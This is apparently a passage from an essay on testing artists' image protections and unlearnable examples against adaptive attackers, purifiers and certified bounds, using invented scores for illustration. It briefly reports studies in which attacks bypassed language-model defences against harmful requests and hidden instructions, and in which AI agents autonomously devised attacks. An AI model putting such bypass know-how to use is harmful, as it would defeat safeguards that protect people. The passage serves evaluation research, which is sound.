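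Testers should take the minimum disruption across purifiers separately for each picture. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends the same approach for attacks on classifiers. Suppose one purifier leaves a disruption of 10 on a portrait and 50 on a landscape, and another leaves 50 and 10. Each averages 30, but an attacker who picks the better one for each picture faces a disruption of only 10. Because image generators produce something different on every run, the best of several attempts looks good partly through luck, so testers need to give unprotected pictures the same number of attempts.

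A measured worst-case score is only an upper limit on the true one, because researchers can try only the purifiers and models they think of. Testing can therefore prove that a protection fails, since one successful attack is enough, but it cannot prove that the protection works.

### Knowledge without freedom of choice

Suppose one attacker has the full source code of X and knows the surrogate and the random choices behind each picture, but may use only model A and no purifier. He faces a disruption of 80. Another attacker, who has never heard of X and uses model C because he likes its pictures, faces a disruption of 5.

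Giving the attacker full knowledge is therefore not enough to make a test strict. This hardly matters for classifiers, where every attacker faces the same model. But an attacker on protected pictures gains from knowledge only if he can act on it, by switching models or building a better purifier. If he picked blindly among the six combinations for X, he would face 32 points on average. If he knew which was best, he would face 4, which is 28 fewer. He could also find the best one by trying all six.

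An attacker who knows how a protection works can design a purifier specifically for it, which trial and error doesn't allow. A full-knowledge test should include at least one such purifier, along with general ones and several unrelated target models. If a purifier designed for Y cut it to 3 on every model, Y would lose its lead over X.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* sets a minimum for testing classifiers, which is that the attacker should know the model's architecture and how its owner trained it, and be able to query it. For image protections, the equivalent is that the attacker should know the algorithm and the type of surrogate, and have a working copy of the tool. The protector can keep a real key secret, if the protection has one. If it relies on randomness, the protector can also withhold the individual draws, but not the probabilities behind them.

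### How defences of classifiers fared

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed without formal proof to withstand attackers with full access. Seven scored well because their gradients misled the standard attack. The paper's own attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

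One of the seven resized and padded each picture at random before classifying it. It kept 32.8% accuracy under its developers' strongest attack, and they had dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. An attack that accounted for the randomness reduced accuracy to zero. Another defence, PixelDefend, cleaned every incoming picture with a generative model, much as purifiers now clean protected art. Its developers reported 46% accuracy, which a new attack reduced to 9%. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked pictures, held up better, with 47% accuracy under attack.

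The share of new defences whose developers had tried an adaptive attack then rose from almost none in 2017 to about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examined thirteen defences that had been tested this way and got past every one. Many developers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the papers that introduced the defences.

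The pattern has continued with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve defences against harmful requests and hidden instructions, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most had found attack success rates near zero. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and the ability to work on large models.

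People who protect images also have to choose their protection before attackers respond, but much of the testing in their field uses a fixed list of purification methods. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) follows earlier work in testing against added noise, blur, JPEG compression, resizing and AI upscaling, and concludes that its protection is robust against common purification. Noisy upscaling, which Hönig and colleagues had found most effective a year earlier, combines two of these methods, added noise and AI upscaling.

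*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) assumes an adaptive attacker from the start and computes its perturbation against the purifier itself. The purifier was harder to disrupt than the model that the attacker fine-tunes, because simply raising the purifier's training error distorted the picture's structure much less. Testing must still include purifiers that the protection was not built for.

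### Objections to so strict a test

Testing under full attacker knowledge matters to artists even though most copiers will never read a paper about image protection. A protection often scores lowest against an attacker who makes no effort to defeat it, as when someone who knows nothing about X happens to use model C.

Defenders can also rely less and less on attackers being too lazy to adapt their attacks. The researchers who broke the thirteen defences in 2020 insisted that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each had to be carefully tailored. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), an AI agent broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises but only 9 of 51 from real research code. *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI agents working without human help had devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. It proposes that any new defence should at least be tested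 against automated attacks of this kind. These agents did not attack image protections, but the work is similar.

Tests should report the time and computing power needed to break a protection alongside its score, so that artists can decide which attackers they are worried about. Security researchers generally don't count the effort an attack takes as protection. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that a defence which takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one which takes a second, and Nasr and colleagues would not count one that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics cards. That standard is right for a bank or a cipher, where one determined attacker is enough to do the damage, but it is too strict for an artist, who benefits whenever a casual copier gives up.

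The next table does this for X and Y, again with invented figures. It uses the earlier knowledge levels, and each attacker can also do everything the attackers above him can.

| Attacker | What he can add | Cost for 20 pictures | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware, happens to use model A | Nothing | None | 80 | 45 |
| Unaware, happens to use model C | Nothing | None | 5 | 30 |
| Aware | A general purifier, any model | Under an hour | 4 | 20 |
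| Querying | A remover trained on before-and-after pairs | A day | 4 | 8 |
| Informed | A remover designed for the algorithm | Several days | 2 | 3 |

This kind of reporting has precedent. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested nine classifier defences against attackers of increasing strength who couldn't see inside the model. Wang, Lu and colleagues similarly varied how many pairs of protected and unprotected pictures the attacker had when testing BridgePure.

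The table can help rank protections even when all of them fail the test. X and Y are practically equal on the last row, but X is better only against copiers who use model A, while Y is much better against those who use model C or a general purifier. Sometimes there is no meaningful ranking. When Zhao and colleagues halved the perturbation budget, all six protections ended up about level with unprotected pictures after purification. Any ranking of those six would reflect noise, so artists are better off without one.

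The hardest problem with a worst-case score is that it can't cover future models, so testers should report the date of each score. They can still estimate how quickly a protection weakens by computing the perturbation only on models that existed at some earlier time and testing it on later ones, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did with image classifiers. This estimate is unnecessary if the protection already scores near zero on current models. It is already fairly clear that protections weaken as new models appear. Pleimling and colleagues found that newer and larger editors generally remove protections better, and recommend testing every new protection against such editors.

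### What counts as disruption

All of these scores depend on a measure of disruption, and the common measures can mislead. In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) found that edits of protected pictures often matched the attacker's prompt better than edits of unprotected ones.

One study protected photos from a collection of about 8,000 with PhotoGuard, then edited the protected and original versions with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each photo had one prompt close to its original caption and one far from it. If the caption described a girl in a pink dress going into a wooden cabin, the close prompt might ask for a boy in a blue shirt going into a brick house, and the far one for two cats on a couch. Two automatic scores, CLIP-S and PAC-S++, measured how well each edit matched its prompt. The edit of the protected photo scored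 as well as or better than the edit of the original in 54% to 68% of cases, depending on the score and the prompt. The share was 68% to 78% when the task was to change a photo's style, and 54% to 57% for paintings protected with Mist or Glaze.

Tang and colleagues suggest that a perturbation acts as extra noise, which gives the model more freedom to follow the prompt. Replacing PhotoGuard's perturbation with plain random noise produced the same trend. Tang and colleagues conclude that these protections may help the people they are meant to stop.

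The finding holds, but it doesn't support so broad a conclusion. Tang and colleagues count a misuse as successful if the edit follows the prompt and also keeps some of the original content, but their scores measure only whether it follows the prompt. If somebody edits a photo of two friends to put them at a wedding, and the protection makes the model draw two strangers at a wedding instead, the edit matches the prompt even though the friends are protected. The study had no human raters who could have noticed the difference. For Mist and Glaze, a share of 54% to 57% is also close to the roughly 50% that a perturbation with no effect would give. The result shows that agreement with the prompt is a poor measure of disruption, and it gives testers a reason to include random noise as a control.

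Two of these researchers, Tang and Bharati, later built a benchmark called *PREEMPT* (2026). They protected faces, paintings and photos of objects, put them through up to four edits in a row, and measured how similar the results were to the originals. Their best idea was to give unprotected pictures the same edits, because an edit is supposed to change the picture even without protection. After one edit, similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.45 for pictures with PhotoGuard's perturbation and from 1.00 to 0.73 for unprotected pictures. The protection accounts for the gap between 0.73 and 0.45.

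Tang and Bharati's main measure, similarity after editing divided by similarity before, is harder to interpret. They read a falling ratio as protection wearing off. But for perturbations low similarity is the goal, as their own tables indicate, so a falling ratio can equally mean that the protection is working or that edits are piling up. They also report that scores after one edit only weakly predict this measure over four edits, with a correlation of about 0.40, but that finding has the same problem. The difference between protected and unprotected pictures is a more reliable measure.

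They left purification out of their main results because they saw it as a separate question about informed attackers who set out to remove the protection. For the artist, it is part of the same question of whether the protection works, and an attacker can use a general purifier without knowing how the protection was designed.

Testers should also score the attacker's final output rather than the cleaned picture. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the purifier GridPure brought pictures protected by PhotoGuard and Mist closer to the originals than EditorClean did, but edits of the pictures GridPure cleaned came out worse.

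Human judgement is the natural check on these tests, but it takes a lot of labour. In the study by Hönig and colleagues, comparing one tool under one attack took 1,000 judgements (ten artists, ten prompts, five raters and two questions). At that rate, testing six protections with six purification options and five target models would take 180,000 judgements for the 180 combinations. Testers can use automatic scores to find the few combinations under which each protection does worst, then have raters judge only those, with unprotected pictures mixed in. Without the human ratings, the search may settle on a combination that defeats the protection by the automatic score but not in the eyes of people.

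### Protections with a proof

A proof would also cover attacks that nobody has tested. The most developed attempt at one concerns unlearnable examples, which are labelled pictures altered so that a classifier trained on them learns nothing useful. In *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) tried to guarantee an upper limit on such a classifier's accuracy.

They begin by training a surrogate classifier on the protected pictures. They then make 1,000 copies of it, add random noise to every weight in each copy, and measure how accurate the copies are on clean pictures. The certified limit is a high percentile of those 1,000 accuracies, plus a margin for sampling error:

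percentile = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ is the size of the noise, q is the probability with which the limit should hold, and η is how far the centre of the noise may move from the surrogate's weights. With q = 0.9, η = 1.0 and σ = 0.8, the percentile is Φ(1.28 + 1.25), or 99.4%, so the limit lies around the sixth-best of the 1,000 copies. A larger η moves the percentile closer to 100%, where 1,000 copies are too few to estimate it and the method produces no limit. The largest η in the paper's tables is 1.0.

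The certified limits look excellent. At η = 1.0, the limit is 13.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 1.5% on CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 1%.

The guarantee, though, covers classifiers whose weights are drawn at random from noise centred near the surrogate. A real attacker instead trains a classifier, searching for the rare weights that work well, and a limit that one random draw in ten may exceed doesn't rule those out. The distance allowed from the surrogate, η, is also small, at 1.0. The surrogate, a ResNet-18, has about 11 million weights, and Wang, Xue and colleagues found that weights from separate training runs typically differed by about 0.01 each, which adds up to a distance of about 33. They argue that the noise is wide enough to cover such differences, but a trained classifier is still not a random draw from that noise.

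Their own experiments show what the guarantee doesn't cover. A classifier trained in the normal way on the protected CIFAR-10 pictures had an accuracy of 11.6%. Further training on clean pictures, a fifth as many as in the full training set, raised that to 72.4%, compared with 78.6% for an older protection without a guarantee. Some of the recovery must come from the clean pictures alone, but most of it required changing the weights by a total distance of no more than 1.0.

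Because the proof concerns the finished weights, it holds however the attacker trains, provided that the resulting classifier is in the certified region. But a successful attack produces a classifier outside that region. A classifier with a different architecture is never in the region, so the certificate does not cover a mismatch between the surrogate and target architectures. Wang, Xue and colleagues tested two other architectures, but only experimentally, and they acknowledge that the certificate covers only some of the attackers a protector would face in practice. Certified defences of classifiers have a similar weakness, since according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* they typically cover only changes too small for the eye to detect.

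*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) tries to guarantee protection against any training algorithm by raising the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier. Even that classifier makes mistakes when some pictures fit more than one class equally well. The paper also tests a realistic mixture in which half the pictures are clean. Training on the clean half of CIFAR-10 alone gave 91.2% accuracy, and adding pictures altered by older methods raised it to 92.5%, so the classifier had learned something from the "unlearnable" pictures. The new method is meant to prevent this. But if people can still tell what the altered pictures show, a classifier that sees as people do will make few mistakes on them.

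An attacker can also change the task. Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, found that unlearnable examples still worked well for training models to outline the objects in a scene. Most tests of unlearnable examples also assume that the attacker trains a model from scratch, but *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) points out that people who train on pictures without permission usually start with a pretrained model. Style mimicry does too, and none of these proofs covers a diffusion model fine-tuned on an artist's pictures.
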